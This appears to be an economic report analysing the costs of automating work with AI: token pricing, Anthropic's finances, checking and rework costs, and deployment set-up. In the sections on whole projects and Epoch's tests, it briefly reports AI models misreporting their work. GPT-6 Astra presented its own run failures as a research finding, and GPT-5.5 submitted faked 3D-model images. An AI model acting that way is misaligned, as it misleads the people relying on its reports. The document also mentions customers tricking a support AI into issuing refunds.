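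Firms can lower their average price per token by choosing cheaper models. If every task were like the agent run in the example, a firm that split its tokens evenly between Fable 5.1 and Sonnet 5.5 would pay 62 cents per million. If it moved to one fifth Fable and four fifths Sonnet, it would pay 45 cents. Ramp reports that some businesses have set company-wide defaults that steer employees away from the most expensive models. It also reports that frontier models, the strongest on sale, fell from 53% of tokens at their August peak to 45% in early September. But their share was even lower at the start of July, so switching to cheaper models cannot explain all of the summer's fall in prices.

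Nearly all of October's fall in the combined average price came from lower average prices at both OpenAI and Anthropic. Switching between the two had little effect. Anthropic's share of tokens rose by 3.7 percentage points between late September and late October. It was slightly cheaper than OpenAI at the start of that period and more expensive at the end, but at either set of prices the shift would have moved the combined average by about half a cent or less.

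Customers that can wait for their results get a 50% discount through batch processing. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic also offers cheaper tokens to businesses that sign multi-year contracts with a minimum spend. Anthropic has estimated that such contracts and price cuts on new models together reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026).

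That is only 3.4% of what the company would otherwise have earned in the third quarter. Even if the cuts applied for just half the quarter, and only to customers who pay by the token, they lowered prices by about 8%. Roytburg reports that Anthropic's effective price fell by 22% between 1 August and early September. Ramp's customers may not be typical, but the gap suggests that caching and model choice did more than official price cuts to lower Anthropic's average price.

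### Did each new frontier model cost twice as much?

In spring 2026, some people claimed that each new frontier model cost about twice as much per token as the one before, and that firms wanting the best AI would therefore face ever higher bills. The launch of Fable 5 seemed to support this claim. In June it cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, twice as much as Opus 4.8.

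But Fable was a new, more expensive tier, and Anthropic kept selling Opus. Within each tier, newer models have mostly been cheaper. Sonnet's input price fell from $3 to $2 between versions 4.6 and 5.5, and that of OpenAI's Sol fell from $4 to $2 between GPT-5.6 and GPT-6, with output prices falling in proportion. The top price has stayed at $10 for input and $50 for output, the price of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

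The claim therefore matched the price of the most expensive model available better than it matched what firms paid. A firm that insists on the strongest model may well have seen its price per token double. Most tasks don't need that model. Ara Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, told Roytburg that businesses were turning to mid-tier models because these had become very good too.

### Whether businesses care what a task costs

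Evidence from 2025 seems to contradict this picture of cost-conscious customers. In *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) studied how businesses used Claude through its API, which lets a customer's own software send requests to the model. The tasks businesses used it for most tended to cost more than less common ones. They found "weak price sensitivity" overall, and concluded that a model's abilities and the value of automating a task seemed to matter more than the cost.

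The pattern is real, but it is a weak test of whether price matters because expensive tasks also tend to be valuable. Suppose a firm pays $2 to have an agent fix a bug, which saves $100 of a developer's time, and 1 cent to have a model sort an email, which saves 20 cents. The firm will be keener to automate the bug fixes even if it cares about cost. Tasks also differ in cost largely because they use different numbers of tokens. A better test of price sensitivity would be how much firms' use of AI for a given task changes when the price of that task changes.

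The data cover only Anthropic's customers, so they leave out firms that found its models too expensive and went elsewhere. Anthropic also has an interest in the conclusion because it charges more than some of its rivals, though Appel and colleagues published the underlying data so that others can check the result. The age of the data is a more serious limitation, because in 2025 most firms' AI bills were still too small to attract much attention.

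The saving formula would also predict weak price sensitivity at the level of the task. In the base example from the first section, doubling the model bill from $5 to $10 reduces the saving from $47 to $42, so a sensible firm keeps automating the task. But it should switch at once if another supplier offers an equally good model for $2.50. Businesses on Ramp appear to behave like this. They have used more tokens as prices fell, and Kharazian told Phillips that a new model can move billions of dollars of spending from one supplier to another within a month.

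### Do prices cover the suppliers' costs?

If suppliers sell tokens at a loss, firms that plan around today's prices may end up paying more than they expect. PitchBook points out that a price cut may reflect cheaper production or a subsidy, and that customers cannot tell which. The best evidence comes from the prospectus that Anthropic filed on 26 October 2026 for its public share sale and amended a week later.

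Anthropic earned $16.28 billion in revenue in the first half of 2026, and Kahn reports that it spent $2.4 billion serving tokens to customers. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after that direct cost, was therefore about 85%. Palazzolo, in *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*, treats the figure as an answer to people who doubted the company's finances. On average, Anthropic was clearly charging more for tokens than it spent serving them.

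The 85% gross margin excludes the computing used to research and train future models, researchers' pay and other costs of running the company. Sacra's figures imply that Anthropic spent about $8.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half, and the gross margin excludes at least $6.5 billion of that.

An accounting choice also affects the gross margin. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, First Read*, notes that Anthropic records sales through cloud companies' marketplaces gross, so its revenue includes the part the cloud company keeps. Suppose a customer pays $100, the cloud company keeps $20 and serving the customer costs $15. If Anthropic records the $20 as a selling expense, its gross margin is 85%. If it counted only the $80 it received as revenue, the margin would be 81%.

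The next table compares revenue with total computing costs. The first-quarter computing and operating figures are the published totals minus the later quarters.

| Anthropic in 2026 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.7 billion | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Computing and infrastructure | $3.4 billion | $5.6 billion | $9.9 billion |
| Revenue per dollar of computing | $1.40 | $2.08 | $1.72 |
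| Operating profit or loss | −$1.7 billion | +$1.0 billion | −$0.6 billion |

By this broader measure, revenue still exceeds the cost of computing, but by much less than the gross margin suggests. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*, reports that computing costs rose from 48% of revenue in the second quarter to 58% in the third. Anthropic had to rent $5 billion of capacity at short notice, which costs much more than booking years ahead. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, notes that the company also blamed its operating loss on $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations.

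The operating loss was $567 million, or 3.3% of revenue. If Anthropic had charged 3.3% more and lost no customers, it would have broken even after paying for research, staff and the donations. Its net loss was $23.3 billion, but $21.9 billion of that came from revaluing convertible notes and similar instruments, which has no bearing on what tokens cost. Excluding the donations and stock-based pay, it made a profit of 15%. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, goes further and calls the company profitable because it took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent in the first half.

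Even if the average customer pays enough to cover the cost of serving them, subscribers who use their full allowance may well not. A $20 monthly subscription costs as much as nine of the agent runs on Opus at list prices. Subscriptions brought in 21% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. A firm that relies on subscriptions has more reason to worry about losing a subsidy than one that pays by the token.

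OpenAI's finances are much weaker, though the available figures are older. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* cites reported accounts for 2025 with revenue of $13.07 billion, costs of $34 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion, which means OpenAI spent $2.60 for every dollar of revenue. But these costs include research and a consumer service with a vast number of users, many of whom pay nothing. OpenAI could still be making money on each token it sells to businesses, but the totals cannot show whether it is.

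### The case that prices must rise

Phillips (2026) observes in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* that the cost of renting GPUs, the chips that run AI models, rose during 2026 while token prices fell. Phillips expects higher borrowing costs and resistance to new data centres to make AI more expensive to provide. The article concludes that the industry's costs exceed what it can charge and that the gap is growing.

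That conclusion is too strong for Anthropic, whose revenue exceeds its computing costs. Token prices can also fall while chip rents rise without the supplier losing money, because the cost of a token also depends on how many tokens a chip produces in an hour. If the rent rises by 30% and better software doubles the chip's output, the cost per token falls by 35%. Rising rents still hurt a supplier that has to rent more capacity in a hurry, as Anthropic did.

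Long-term commitments are a stronger reason to expect higher prices. Anthropic has signed contracts worth $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that about half of the spending falls before the end of 2030. Sacra puts the amount due in the 12 months after September 2026 at $69.8 billion. To keep bringing in $1.72 of revenue for each dollar spent on computing, Anthropic would need about $120 billion of revenue in that year, compared with an annual rate of $68 billion in the third quarter. Many of its customers can reduce their usage or leave with little or no notice, and its contracted future revenue was only $13.8 billion at the end of September.

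If usage keeps growing quickly, Anthropic can reach $120 billion without raising prices, since its revenue grew by 47% in the third quarter alone. It would most need higher prices if demand stalled, but customers would then be least willing to pay them. If growth disappoints, the commitments make a financial crisis at a supplier more likely. They are weaker evidence that firms would end up paying more, since the supplier's creditors and shareholders might bear much of the loss instead.

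Some current prices are explicitly temporary. OpenAI, for example, described its price for GPT-5.6 Sol as promotional and guaranteed it only until 21 November 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI together received 96% of token spending in Ramp's October sample, so if one of them stopped competing on price, the other could charge more.

### The case that prices will keep falling

For now, OpenAI and Anthropic are competing hard on price. OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% after its launch, making it cheaper than some Chinese models that anyone can download and run. Anthropic announced its own cuts in August. Roytburg reports that Anthropic had charged nearly twice as much as OpenAI for most of the year. Kharazian took this as a sign that Anthropic had some pricing power, but that it was shrinking. By late October the gap had narrowed to a third.

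Downloadable models also limit how far prices can rise. Only 3.6% of businesses on Ramp used them in August, by a measure based on services that give access to many models, so they explain little of the fall so far among Ramp's customers. But they can affect what a firm pays even if it doesn't use them, because more customers would find it worth switching if Anthropic and OpenAI doubled their prices for routine work.

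Production costs should fall too. Anthropic expects to replace its short-term capacity with cheaper long-term capacity as new data centres open, and Dina reports that TechCrunch considered the drop in Anthropic's margin more likely to be temporary than lasting. Suppliers can also spread the cost of running a model by serving more customers at once on each chip.

Much of the suppliers' spending is on research, which doesn't set a minimum price for tokens. Once a company has trained a model, it gains from selling any extra token for more than it costs to serve, even if the price contributes little to the research. Competition can therefore push prices well below the level that would pay for new models. A company that stopped training would fall behind, so it can keep selling at such prices only while investors cover the difference. Hutcheson (2026), in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*,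 uses Anthropic's expansion to argue that finance is unlikely to be what limits computing growth in the near term. Epoch AI's Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, finds that spending on computing is quadrupling each year at Anthropic and tripling at OpenAI.

The price of a given level of AI ability will probably keep falling, though perhaps more slowly than in 2026. Firms are more likely to face higher costs from smaller discounts, tighter subscription limits and expensive new top models than from price rises on the models they already use.

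Even a steep price rise would leave much of the saving from automation. If a supplier charged 2.6 times as much, enough to cover OpenAI's 2025 costs if it lost no customers, the model bill in the base example would rise from $5 to $13 and the saving would fall from $47 to $39. The rise would reduce the saving most where an agent uses many tokens to save little labour. On GPT-6 Astra, the cost of the agent run in the example would rise from $7.83 to about $20, more than the $15 that a quarter of an hour of a developer's time costs at $60 an hour.

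Suppliers may also stop charging by the token. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, said in September that she would like business customers to pay only for completed work. In the base example, where 70% of attempts succeed, a supplier would have to charge at least $7.14 per completed task to earn the same $5 per attempt. The supplier would then pay the model costs of failed attempts, but the firm would still have to pay people to identify them.

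## The cost of failed attempts, checking and rework

If a supplier charged only for completed work, its customers would not pay for the tokens used in failed attempts, but tokens are a small part of the cost of a failure. How much a firm saves depends much more on whether anyone notices the failure and what the firm does afterwards.

### Trying again instead of redoing the work

In the base example from the first section, where 70% of attempts succeed, a person takes over after one failed attempt. The firm could instead run the AI again until a result passes the check. If every attempt succeeds with the same probability s, whatever happened before, a success takes 1/s attempts on average, and

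**Cost per accepted result = (m + r·w)/s**

The formula includes the cost of checking, r·w, because someone has to check the failed attempts too. In the base example, an attempt and its check cost $29 and a success takes 1.43 attempts on average, so an accepted result costs about $41. Set-up adds $8, for a total of $49, compared with $73 when a person redoes the failures. If the formula left out checking, an accepted result would appear to cost only $7 before set-up.

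Erol, El and colleagues (2025) left out the cost of checking answers in *Cost-of-Pass*. They divided the token cost of an attempt by the probability of a correct answer. For each question, they counted either that result or the cost of hiring an expert, whichever was cheaper. On problems from AIME, a difficult school mathematics contest, the average cost was $15.33 with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, and $2.03 with o3-mini, a model trained to reason at length. The cost of solving such problems halved every few months between May 2024 and February 2025.

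A firm could match those figures only if it knew in advance which questions the model could answer and could recognise correct answers at no cost. Erol and colleagues also tested two common ways of using more tokens on a question: taking the most frequent of several answers, and having the model revise its own answer. Neither raised accuracy enough to be worth much.

Zellinger and Thomson (2025) object in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* that repeated attempts at the same question are not independent. A model that is right 70% of the time may get the same questions right and the same ones wrong on every attempt. It would then have a 70% chance of answering a new question correctly, but almost no chance of correctly answering one it has just failed.

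Suppose the AI can never do 20% of a firm's tasks and succeeds in 87.5% of attempts at the others, so its overall success rate on the first attempt is still 70%. Two thirds of the tasks it fails at first are impossible, so a second attempt succeeds only 29% of the time, and a third only 5%. Making and checking another attempt costs $29, and a success avoids $120 of manual work, so a retry is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 24%. The firm should therefore try twice and then give the task to a person. This costs $71 per task on average, hardly less than the $73 it pays without retries.

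In *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative*, Perrett, Elliott and colleagues (2026) show how much repeated attempts at the same job can vary. They had ChatGPT Codex 5.2, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since overtaken, write 20 separate scripts for a task from a 2016 competition, in which statisticians estimated the effect of a treatment in 7,700 simulated datasets. Three scripts failed to run. Eight did about as well as the middle-ranking human entries, and five made extreme errors, which in two cases exceeded 100 billion standard deviations.

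Because the results varied so much, a second attempt could clearly help. But no script matched the best human entries, and none used the family of methods that has consistently done well on this kind of problem. If a firm kept running the same model, its scripts would probably keep leaving those methods out.

The firm would also have to recognise the good scripts. The organisers could score each one because they had simulated the data and knew the right answers, but a firm analysing its own customers would not know them. Anyone can spot a script that crashes or is wrong by a factor of billions. But nearly all the scripts also gave margins of error that were too narrow, which a reader cannot see from the results.

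### When the check misses an error

Suppose the check catches a share d of the failures, and each one it misses costs the firm L. The expected cost of a task is then

**m + r·w + F/N + (1 − s)·(d·h·w + (1 − d)·L)**

If the check in the base example catches 90% of failures, three in every hundred tasks contain an undetected error. If each of those errors costs $1,000, the cost per task rises from $73 to about $99, and the saving falls from $47 to $21. The saving disappears if a missed error costs about $1,690. That is slightly above the $1,570 in the first section because the firm does not spend $120 redoing each failure it misses.

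The next table compares three levels of checking. The two checks take 24 minutes each. Doing the task by hand costs $120, assuming people make no costly mistakes.

| Cost of a missed error | No check | Check catches 90% | Check catches 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $43 | $72 | $73 |
| $1,000 | $313 | $99 | $76 |
| $10,000 | $3,013 | $369 | $103 |

When a missed error costs less than about $210, the firm saves money by skipping a check that catches 90% of errors and accepting the mistakes. When a missed error costs $10,000, AI is cheaper than a person only if the check catches almost every error. In the middle row, catching 99% of errors instead of 90% saves another $24, so the firm could spend up to twice as long on checking to reach 99%.

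L is harder to estimate than the other terms. Zellinger and Thomson try it for medical diagnosis, starting from an average malpractice payment of about $500,000. They assume that one diagnosis in 100 is wrong, that one in 100,000 leads to a lawsuit, and that two thirds of lawsuits follow a genuine error. On those figures, one wrong diagnosis in 1,500 ends in a payment, which makes the average error cost $333. (They also give a rounder figure of about $1,000.)

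This includes only what the doctor or insurer pays, not the harm to patients who never sue. A firm that bases L on its own legal risk will check less carefully than its customers want.

### Studies of short tasks

Zellinger and Thomson used this approach to test whether an expensive model is worth its price. They gave 500 of the hardest questions from MATH, a standard mathematics test, to three reasoning models and three cheaper models. The reasoning models cost 10 to 100 times as much per question but made far fewer mistakes. If waiting cost nothing, they were the better choice once a mistake cost more than a few cents (the paper gives both one cent and 20 cents as the threshold). If a minute of waiting cost $5, the threshold rose to about $10 per mistake.

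They also tested a cheaper setup, in which a small model answers first and passes the question to a large one when its confidence is low. Using the large model for everything was usually better once a mistake cost more than 10 cents. They recommend that firms automating human work normally buy the strongest model. However, their calculation includes the cost of errors but not the cost of finding them.

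In *Artificial Effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) ran 23 models 20 times on each of eight tasks that economists use to measure how hard people work, such as adding numbers or copying distorted text. Average accuracy ranged from 100% for addition to 25% for small sudoku puzzles. The two best models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 82.5% correctly for less than 25 cents per 20 attempts, or at most 1.5 cents per correct answer. At a payment of 25 cents per correct answer, profit across all 23 models ranged from $2.66 to $3.92 per 20 attempts.

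Someone can earn that profit by submitting every answer if there is no penalty for wrong ones. An employer who needs correct answers has to check them, and 25 cents pays for about 17 seconds of an average full-time worker's time. Belotti and colleagues had no reason to include the cost of checking, because they were studying whether participants in online experiments could cheat with AI.

The gap between human and AI costs is even wider in *LLMs Can Assist with Proposal Selection at Large User Facilities* (Ding, Thomson and colleagues, 2025), which compares people and AI at ranking researchers' requests to use the neutron beams at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. A human review costs an estimated $54.90, assuming it takes an hour. The AI method compares every pair of proposals, at less than half a cent per pair. For 50 proposals, the 1,225 comparisons would cost about $5.60, whereas three human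 reviews of each proposal would cost more than $8,200.

The AI's rankings mostly agreed fairly well with the human ones, and were no worse at identifying proposals that later led to publications. But Ding and colleagues suggest that the review committee examine the proposals on which the two rankings differ most. If the committee spent an hour on each of five proposals, its time would cost about $275, nearly 50 times as much as the AI. The method would still be much cheaper than full human review, but almost all of its cost would be wages.

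### Whole projects

The Remote Labor Index tests AI on much larger pieces of work. It contains 240 real projects from the freelance site Upwork, in 23 fields including architecture, animation and data analysis. Freelancers took a median of 11.5 hours per project. Human reviewers compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work.

According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese press report, the best agent completed 2.5% of the projects in October 2025, and Claude Fable 5 completed 16.1% in July 2026. Fable 5 attempted only 218 of the projects, but would still have scored 14.6% if it had failed all the rest. In November, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, about twice what its own Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each scored.

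The index doesn't include the cost of reviewing the AI's work, but we can use these scores to estimate a client's total cost. The July test limited spending to $150 per project for Fable 5 and $50 for the other models. The projects were worth about $600 each on average. Suppose a client spends the full $150 on AI, pays someone $60 to check the result for an hour, and pays a freelancer $600 whenever the AI fails. With a success rate of 16.1%, the average project costs $713, so hiring the freelancer from the start would be cheaper. With a success rate of 41.3% and the same limit, the average project costs $562.

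Even at the November score, the client saves $38, or 6%. The saving would be larger if most runs cost less than the limit, or if the client could tell which projects suit AI. It would disappear if the check took an hour and forty minutes, which is plausible for a building design or an animation.

These calculations treat a project as either acceptable or worthless, which can understate how useful AI is. Epoch AI, a research institute, tested models on tasks from its own staff's jobs, such as designing a graphic and planning a research project. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria that Epoch applies to its employees, but Epoch would have rejected or revised every result (Hong, Burnham and Bye, *We tried to automate Epoch*, 2026). In November, Hong tested six models, including the two newest, and again none met Epoch's standard (*How good are Fable 5.2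 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026).

AI may still save money when its drafts fail, because a person may be able to repair a draft faster than they could start again. An all-or-nothing measure leaves this out, so it would show a success rate of zero on these tasks and no savings. If nothing passed the check in the base example but a repair took 40% as long as the whole task, the firm would pay $85 instead of $120. It would save money as long as repairs took less than 69% as long as the whole task.

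Hong and colleagues caution that the models may have met the easier criteria, so a score of 65% could leave more than 35% of the work to do. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set such a low token limit that 22% of the runs returned no answer, and it presented those failures as a finding about the models. Someone would have to notice the mistake and rerun the experiment, so the finished write-up would save them little work.

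### What time horizons say about cost

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tracks their progress by time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. The horizon on mostly software tasks was about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

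A 27-hour horizon means that a model has a 50% success rate on tasks that take a person 27 hours. At $60 an hour, an attempt at such a task avoids $810 of labour on average. The firm saves money if running the model, checking its work and setting up the task cost less than that in total. The horizon includes none of these costs. Software that takes a person 27 hours to write may take several hours to check, unless the firm already has tests for it.

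The length of the horizon is uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under different assumptions, but that a plausible error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, lengthened the horizons by 28% to 47%. A firm pays people for their failed attempts too, so a fair estimate of h should include them.

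A firm also cannot work out its own success rate from the length of its tasks. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with length. On the Remote Labor Index, longer projects were not reliably harder for AI.

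Success also depends on whether the work has a clear right answer. In METR's November tests, models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Work of this kind is expensive because AI fails at it more often and only a skilled person can spot the failures.

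### A security team's costs with AI

*From Hype to ROI* (Casoria, Araldo and colleagues, 2026) calculates all of these costs together for a modelled security operations centre, the team that investigates possible attacks on an organisation's computers. The team receives 1,000 alerts a day, and software filters out all but about 208. An analyst spends 10 minutes on a minor incident, 30 on a medium one and 60 on a serious one. Analysts cost between $59 and $101 an hour, depending on seniority. Without AI, the work takes about 69 analyst hours a day and costs about $4,800.

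When the AI's answer is right, the analyst needs 75% of the usual time, which includes writing the prompt and checking the answer. When it is wrong, the analyst finds out only at the end and starts again, so the incident takes 175% of the usual time. With an accuracy of s,

**Analysts' time with AI = 0.75·s + 1.75·(1 − s) = 1.75 − s**

as a share of their time without it. An AI that is right 75% of the time therefore saves them nothing. Each percentage point of accuracy above that saves 1% of their time.

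Casoria and colleagues considered six types of model: three that the organisation pays for by the token and three that it runs itself on rented chips. The table shows average costs calculated from the paper's inputs, excluding set-up, as a share of the cost without AI.

| Model | Accuracy | Analysts | Tokens or chips | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By the token, strong | 92% | 83% | 2% | 85% |
| By the token, medium | 87% | 88% | Under 1% | 88% |
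| By the token, weak | 58% | 117% | 2% | 119% |
| Self-run, strong | 88% | 87% | 20% | 107% |
| Self-run, medium | 75% | 100% | 4% | 104% |
| Self-run, weak | 45% | 130% | 4% | 134% |

Only two models save money, and they are the most accurate of those priced by the token. The strong self-run model saves analysts nearly as much time, but it needs five chips that cost $960 a day regardless of how many alerts arrive. For the best model, halving the token price would save about as much as raising accuracy by one percentage point.

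The organisation also has to recover its set-up costs, which Casoria and colleagues spread over three years. They ran 10,000 simulations of each case with inputs that varied around the averages. When the inputs varied only slightly, the accurate token-priced models had at least an 80% chance of making a profit if set-up cost less than 10% of the original staff bill, or about $530,000 over the three years. When the inputs varied by 25%, no model had an 80% chance of making a profit.

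Casoria and colleagues then varied how people work with the AI. If analysts could recognise wrong answers without losing any time, the organisation could afford to spend up to 20% of the staff bill on set-up. If the AI worked alone and people handled only its failures, it could afford to spend 80% to 90%. Letting the AI work alone makes such a large difference because, when analysts work with it, even a correct answer takes up 75% of their usual time.

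This is the most favourable case, and it makes the awkward assumption that people find and redo all the wrong answers without reviewing any of the correct ones. Casoria and colleagues deal with missed errors separately, using an average cost of $10.22 million for a data breach in the United States. With the best model and set-up at 10% of the staff bill, one extra breach about every seven years would cancel the entire saving. If each incident needs one answer, the model would give about 44,000 wrong answers in that time, and almost all of them would have to be harmless or caught in some other way for the saving to hold.

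Most configurations in the study lose money partly because it includes models that no firm has a reason to choose, such as one that is right 45% of the time. The more telling result is that even the best model saves only 15%, before set-up costs, when people check its work.

That 15% may be too low. The accuracy figures come from tests that are mainly multiple-choice, and many of the AI models tested are obsolete. The assumed 25% time saving comes from studies of people using AI at work, who presumably lost some time to its mistakes, so adding rework separately probably counts some of that time twice. Casoria and colleagues also relied on experienced practitioners for how long each incident takes, and have not yet compared their model with a real team's records.

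### How much time checking and correcting takes

People are poor judges of how much time AI saves them. In a METR trial in early 2025, experienced open-source developers took about 20% longer on tasks when they could use AI, but estimated afterwards that it had made them 20% faster. At those rates, a task that takes two hours without AI would take 144 minutes with it, but the developer would believe it had taken 96. At $60 an hour, that 48-minute error is worth $48, which is more than the saving in the base example.

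The slowdown is weak evidence about today's AI tools, which have improved a lot since. METR began a larger trial in August 2025, but Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) concluded in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that its data were unreliable. Many developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, which probably removed some of the people who gained most from it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. And some developers ran several agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long each task took.

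That last problem affects any firm that tries to measure r. If an agent works for three hours while a developer supervises two others, the firm's labour cost for that task covers only the minutes the developer spent giving instructions, reading the results and fixing them. Few firms record these minutes separately.

Surveys cover more kinds of work than trials do, but rely on people's own estimates. In a 2025 survey by BetterUp Labs and Stanford's Social Media Lab, 40% of US office workers said that in the past month they had received AI-generated work that looked finished but wasn't. They estimated that each case took nearly two hours to deal with, or about $90 at the average private-sector labour cost. This cost is part of L in the formula, because it falls on a colleague after the sender has failed to check the work. Workday, a business software company, reported in January 2026 that employees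 lost nearly 40% of the time AI saved them to correcting and rewriting its output.

Both companies sell products that they present as remedies, and developers in METR's trial misjudged how AI affected their own speed, so the surveys' exact numbers are doubtful. People may overestimate the time they lose as well as the time they save, since a bad document from a colleague is easy to remember. The surveys are better evidence that rework is common than of how many hours it takes.

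Results also vary with the worker's skill. Casoria and colleagues cite a trial in which security analysts worked 22% to 26% faster with AI overall, while experts were about 26% slower on one task. They also cite a study in which people found it harder to edit an inaccurate draft than to write the text from scratch. An expert has less to gain from a draft and may take just as long to check it.

Google DeepMind's records show that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer the work or contribute to it, Decrypt reported in October 2026. The figure doesn't measure how much time people spent. The saving could be large if steering usually means writing a few sentences of instructions, but it may not be if it means reading every line.

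### Do better models and automatic tests remove the need for review?

Many of these costs should fall as models improve, because better models fail less often. If failures become rare enough, the firm can stop checking every result. In the base example with a 90% check and $1,000 for each missed error, checking stops being worthwhile once the AI succeeds about 97% of the time. If a missed error costs $10,000, the success rate has to be above 99.7%. Firms could therefore stop routinely checking product descriptions long before they stop checking contracts.

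Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable basic chart on the first try, so Epoch removed that task from its test and now partly automates it. Bad charts are also easy to spot and replace, so Epoch loses little when the model gets one wrong.

Better models can also reduce the human time spent on tasks that still need people. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight working hours to make a model-training program run faster. METR randomly assigned each person to use Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. At $60 an hour, the 3.6 hours saved are worth about $216, so Fable 5 would be cheaper unless its tokens cost at least that much more.

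The pilot counted only the time people actively spent on the task, which is close to what a firm needs to know. But it compared one AI model with another rather than with unaided work, and the task was unusually easy to check, since anyone can time a program before and after a change.

Automatic tests reduce r most when they measure what the customer wants. For example, a computer can measure whether a program runs faster or check a mathematical proof written in a formal language. In ordinary software, tests catch many failures for a few cents, but they cover only what somebody thought to test. A person may still have to decide whether the program does what the customer asked for and whether the next developer will be able to maintain it.

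Where no such test exists, a firm might have a second AI review the work. In the July round of the Remote Labor Index, one agent examined another's work as a demanding client would and sent it back for changes. The Center for AI Safety, which runs the index with Scale AI, thought the extra spending improved the work. But when the Center tried to replace its human judges with AI, the AI judges overstated GPT-5.5's success rate by a factor of almost three and Opus 4.8's by a factor of about two and a half. If a client had relied on the AI judges, roughly two thirds of the GPT-5.5 work it accepted would have been unusable.

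新智元 attributes this to the difficulty of the review. To judge a 3D model, the reviewer has to open it in the right software and inspect it from all sides, which AI still does badly. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted faked images of a 3D model, and the only way to find out was to open the file and inspect the shape. An AI reviewer can save a firm a lot of labour by catching routine mistakes before a person sees them, but a person still has to open the file for projects like this one.

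## Set-up costs and the bottlenecks that slow adoption

A firm pays for tokens, checking and rework each time it gives a task to AI, but it pays most of the set-up cost before the first useful result and recovers it only if enough tasks follow. Customer support, where firms are spending more on AI, is a good example. Kharazian found that support teams made up 13.3% of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department in October 2026, up from 0.8% in June.

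### One deployment, from pilot to routine use

Suppose an online retailer wants AI to answer customers' questions about orders, deliveries and refunds. An employee takes 12 minutes per query at a loaded wage of $30 an hour, so each query costs $6. The AI resolves 60% of queries, which saves an average of $3.60 in labour per query. Each AI attempt costs 20 cents, and paying employees to read a sample of the conversations adds 40 cents per query. The retailer therefore saves $3.00 per query before set-up costs. The hypothetical set-up budget in the table totals $300,000.

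| Stage | What the retailer pays for | Cost | What can stall it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | A trial licence and staff time to test the AI on old queries | $30,000 | Managers have not agreed what counts as success |
| Data | Correcting help pages and removing personal details from past conversations | $50,000 | Another department controls the records, or they contradict each other |
| Software links | Connections to the order and payment systems | $90,000 | The order system is too old to accept requests from other software |
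| Security and legal review | Specialists' time and changes to the supplier's contract | $30,000 | Reviewers have a backlog, or the supplier wants to keep customer data |
| Redesigned work | Rules for refunds and for passing customers to a person | $40,000 | Managers disagree about what the AI may decide |
| Training | Employees' time away from customers | $20,000 | Employees are too busy or don't trust the AI |
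| Tests and monitoring | Test cases, alerts and a way to switch the AI off | $40,000 | Nobody knows how often employees gave wrong answers before |

A successful pilot can be a poor guide to the later stages. In a pilot, the AI may only draft replies to old queries, with an employee reading each one. In live use, it has to look up orders to tell customers where their parcels are, and it needs permission to change payment records before it can issue refunds. The retailer could save $90,000 by skipping the software links, but the AI could then answer only general questions. If its success rate fell from 60% to 25% as a result, the saving per query, before set-up costs, would drop from $3.00 to $0.90.

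Access to live systems also makes the security review harder, because a dishonest customer might trick the AI into paying a refund or revealing someone else's address. If the team decides late in the project to connect the AI to another system, the reviewers may have to start again.

The AI will probably resolve the easier queries and leave employees with the harder ones. If the queries it resolves would have taken a person only 8 minutes each, it avoids $2.40 of labour per query instead of $3.60, and the saving before set-up costs is $1.80. A pilot that reports only the share of queries resolved would not show this reduction.

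Before launch, someone has to accept responsibility for the AI's errors. If it wrongly promises a $200 refund in one query per thousand and the retailer pays, these errors cost an average of 20 cents per query, as much as the model bill. The retailer can limit the loss by having a person approve large refunds, though this adds to review time. It also has to agree with the supplier on who pays for the AI's mistakes, and a dispute over this can delay the launch.

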